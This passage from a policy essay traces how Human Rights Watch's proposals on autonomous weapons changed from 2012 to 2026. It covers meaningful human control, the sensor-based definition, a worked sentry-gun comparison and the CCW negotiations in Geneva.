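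The campaign's 2019 paper replaced the single ban with three obligations. States would have a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without such control. For all other weapons that select and engage targets, they would have "positive obligations" to ensure that armies used them only with meaningful human control. The campaign added that a treaty "could" also prohibit weapons that select people as targets, even under meaningful human control. By February 2020, Docherty was listing this second prohibition as part of the proposal. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* adopted the whole structure in October 2020.

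This solved a problem with the 2012 definition, which did not make clear whether a category described a machine or the way an army was using it. The ban on development, production and use applies to a gun whose design always gives its operator too little time, while an army that leaves a gun people can supervise to an exhausted operator with too many screens breaks the rules on use. The new structure therefore separates unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of weapons, which Schmitt and Thurnher had accused Human Rights Watch of confusing.

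Docherty's example of a weapon that lacks control by nature is also new. The operators in the 2012 report had too little time or too many aircraft, whereas in 2020 she described systems too complex for their users to understand, "like those that apply force based on machine learning". An operator might have two minutes to veto an attack and still not know why the software chose that target. Read broadly, however, the example could cover most weapons that recognise targets with modern AI, including ones that perform very well in tests.

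Docherty wrote that adding regulations to the ban would fill a gap, because armies could use some weapons in objectionable ways even if their design is not objectionable. The regulations would also cover technology that the drafters could not foresee, while allowing new technology that stays under meaningful human control. She denied that they would create exceptions to the ban. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, Human Rights Watch added that a duty governing the use of force, rather than a particular machine, would cover algorithms throughout the targeting process. That could include software that only recommends targets, which the 2012 definition classed as in-the-loop even if officers approved its suggestions carelessly.

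Docherty does not say in her papers how the organisation had answered its own objections of 2015. The two positions are partly compatible, since in 2015 it opposed regulation as a substitute for a ban, not as an addition to one. But the later proposal moved some weapons from the ban to the rules. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wanted to ban a swarm that one operator could not supervise adequately. Under the later proposal, an army could own a swarm that attacked only equipment, provided that enough people could control it and the army assigned them. Monitors would then have to examine how the army staffed the swarm in each operation, which is the kind of enforcement Human Rights Watch had warned about.

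The later papers also narrowed the ban on development, which Anderson and Waxman had called unworkable because civilian and military software overlap. Docherty would prohibit research only if its results could be used solely in fully autonomous weapons, or if someone explicitly intended them for such weapons. An engineer could still write software for a rescue drone, or target-recognition software for a gun that needs human approval to fire, although an army might later remove that requirement.

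### "Autonomous weapons systems"

The second change was in the name. By December 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) was using the term "autonomous weapons systems" and calling for both prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines these as systems that "select and engage targets based on sensor processing, rather than human inputs". Someone activates the weapon, its software compares data from cameras, radar or heat sensors with a description of a target, and the weapon fires when the software finds a match. The organisation's web page *Killer Robots* has nearly the same definition.

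The sensor test comes from the 2019 treaty paper, which credits an article by Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36. The campaign then used the test only to set the scope of the treaty, and reserved the term "fully autonomous weapons" for weapons without meaningful human control. In 2025 Human Rights Watch used the broader term for the whole class and then said which of these weapons it wanted to prohibit.

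Under the 2012 scheme, Human Rights Watch had to call the Phalanx "automatic" to keep it out of the ban. That awkward step was no longer necessary, because an autonomous weapons system could now be acceptable. Docherty could therefore write that the treaty would cover Phalanx and Iron Dome but would probably not restrict them, because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled environments, shoot at munitions and allow a human override. She did not say whether half a second would be enough for that override. Her description of Iron Dome had also changed. "Losing Humanity" had reported that the system needed an operator's command for each launch.

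The broader term also covers weapons that already exist. In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but in 2025 it wrote that weapons with varying degrees of autonomy had existed for years, and its examples included loitering munitions and missile defences. It justified the wide scope by saying that states should assess every system that selects targets by sensor, so that no dangerous type escapes regulation, now or after further advances. The chapter that defines the term doesn't explain why Human Rights Watch dropped the word "fully".

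### One gun under both definitions

Suppose the sentry gun is on its veto setting and fires at people after a ten-second countdown. The operator needs eight seconds to judge a picture, and alerts arrive one at a time.

Under the 2012 definition, this gun was an on-the-loop weapon outside the ban, but with a five-second countdown it would have counted as fully autonomous and the ban would have covered it.

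Under Human Rights Watch's 2025 definition, the gun is an autonomous weapons system with either countdown, because software selects the target from sensor data. Human Rights Watch adds that such systems fire "without approval of or review by a human operator", and an army might argue that an operator watching the countdown is reviewing the shot. But Docherty had placed Phalanx and Iron Dome within the treaty's scope despite their overrides, so a veto probably doesn't take a weapon out of the definition. The proposed treaty would prohibit the gun because it targets people, even if its operator caught every mistake.

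If the gun fires only at mortar rounds, the results are different again.

| Gun on its veto setting | 2012 definition | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at people after ten seconds | On-the-loop, outside the ban | Prohibited |
| Fires at people after five seconds | Fully autonomous, banned | Prohibited |
| Fires at mortar rounds after ten seconds | On-the-loop, outside the ban | Allowed with meaningful human control |
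| Fires at mortar rounds after five seconds | Fully autonomous, unless exempt as an automatic defence | Probably allowed, if limits on its targets and location make up for the short veto |

Human Rights Watch now judges weapons that shoot at people by whether they can fire without human approval, not by how well a human supervises them. Tom Malinowski used the same test in January 2013. For weapons that shoot at objects, a short time to veto an attack counts against the weapon but is not decisive.

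The 2025 proposal is less clear about vehicles with people inside. Human Rights Watch objects to weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to represent people. A weapon that searches for the shape of a tank will kill the crew, but its data represent a tank, so the proposed ban on targeting people might not cover it. The army using it would still need meaningful human control. Malinowski, by contrast, had wanted a person to approve every torpedo fired at a submarine.

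In a statement to the Geneva talks in May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) said that people should exercise that control "at the time of attack, not long before". It accepted that control need not be absolute, and said that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. *Losing Humanity* made the same argument about overrides in 2012. The rule about timing is hard to reconcile with Docherty's tolerance of missile defences, where the crew makes most of its decisions before a missile appears. Human Rights Watch could reply that intercepting a missile requires little judgment, but its example of why timing matters was proportionality, and it did not say how its rule would apply to targets with no people aboard.

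### The draft text in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members restrict particular weapons and decide by consensus. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026), Human Rights Watch approved of most of the draft definition under negotiation, but wanted to delete "lethal" and feared that "identify" could narrow the range of weapons covered. Its own one-sentence definition contains neither word. The statement does not explain how the narrowing might happen, but one possibility is that officers load a photograph of a particular truck into a weapon and send it to search for a match. Their government might then claim that people had identified the target, even though the weapon decided which truck matched the photograph.

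The larger disagreement was about what the draft would prohibit. The draft required states to preserve "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase Human Rights Watch was willing to accept in place of "meaningful human control". But Human Rights Watch also asked for a clear prohibition on weapons that inherently lack such control and a ban on weapons that target people, and the draft contained neither.

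By September, Human Rights Watch was asking for less than before. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered by Docherty, it urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and said that the ban on targeting people could wait for treaty negotiations. Docherty praised a paragraph on human control that called for a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The paragraph would also let only humans change the weapon's targets and mission. She did not repeat the point that an operator needs enough time to use the off switch.

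The treaty's members ended their review conference on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked consensus, although Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave its group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted.
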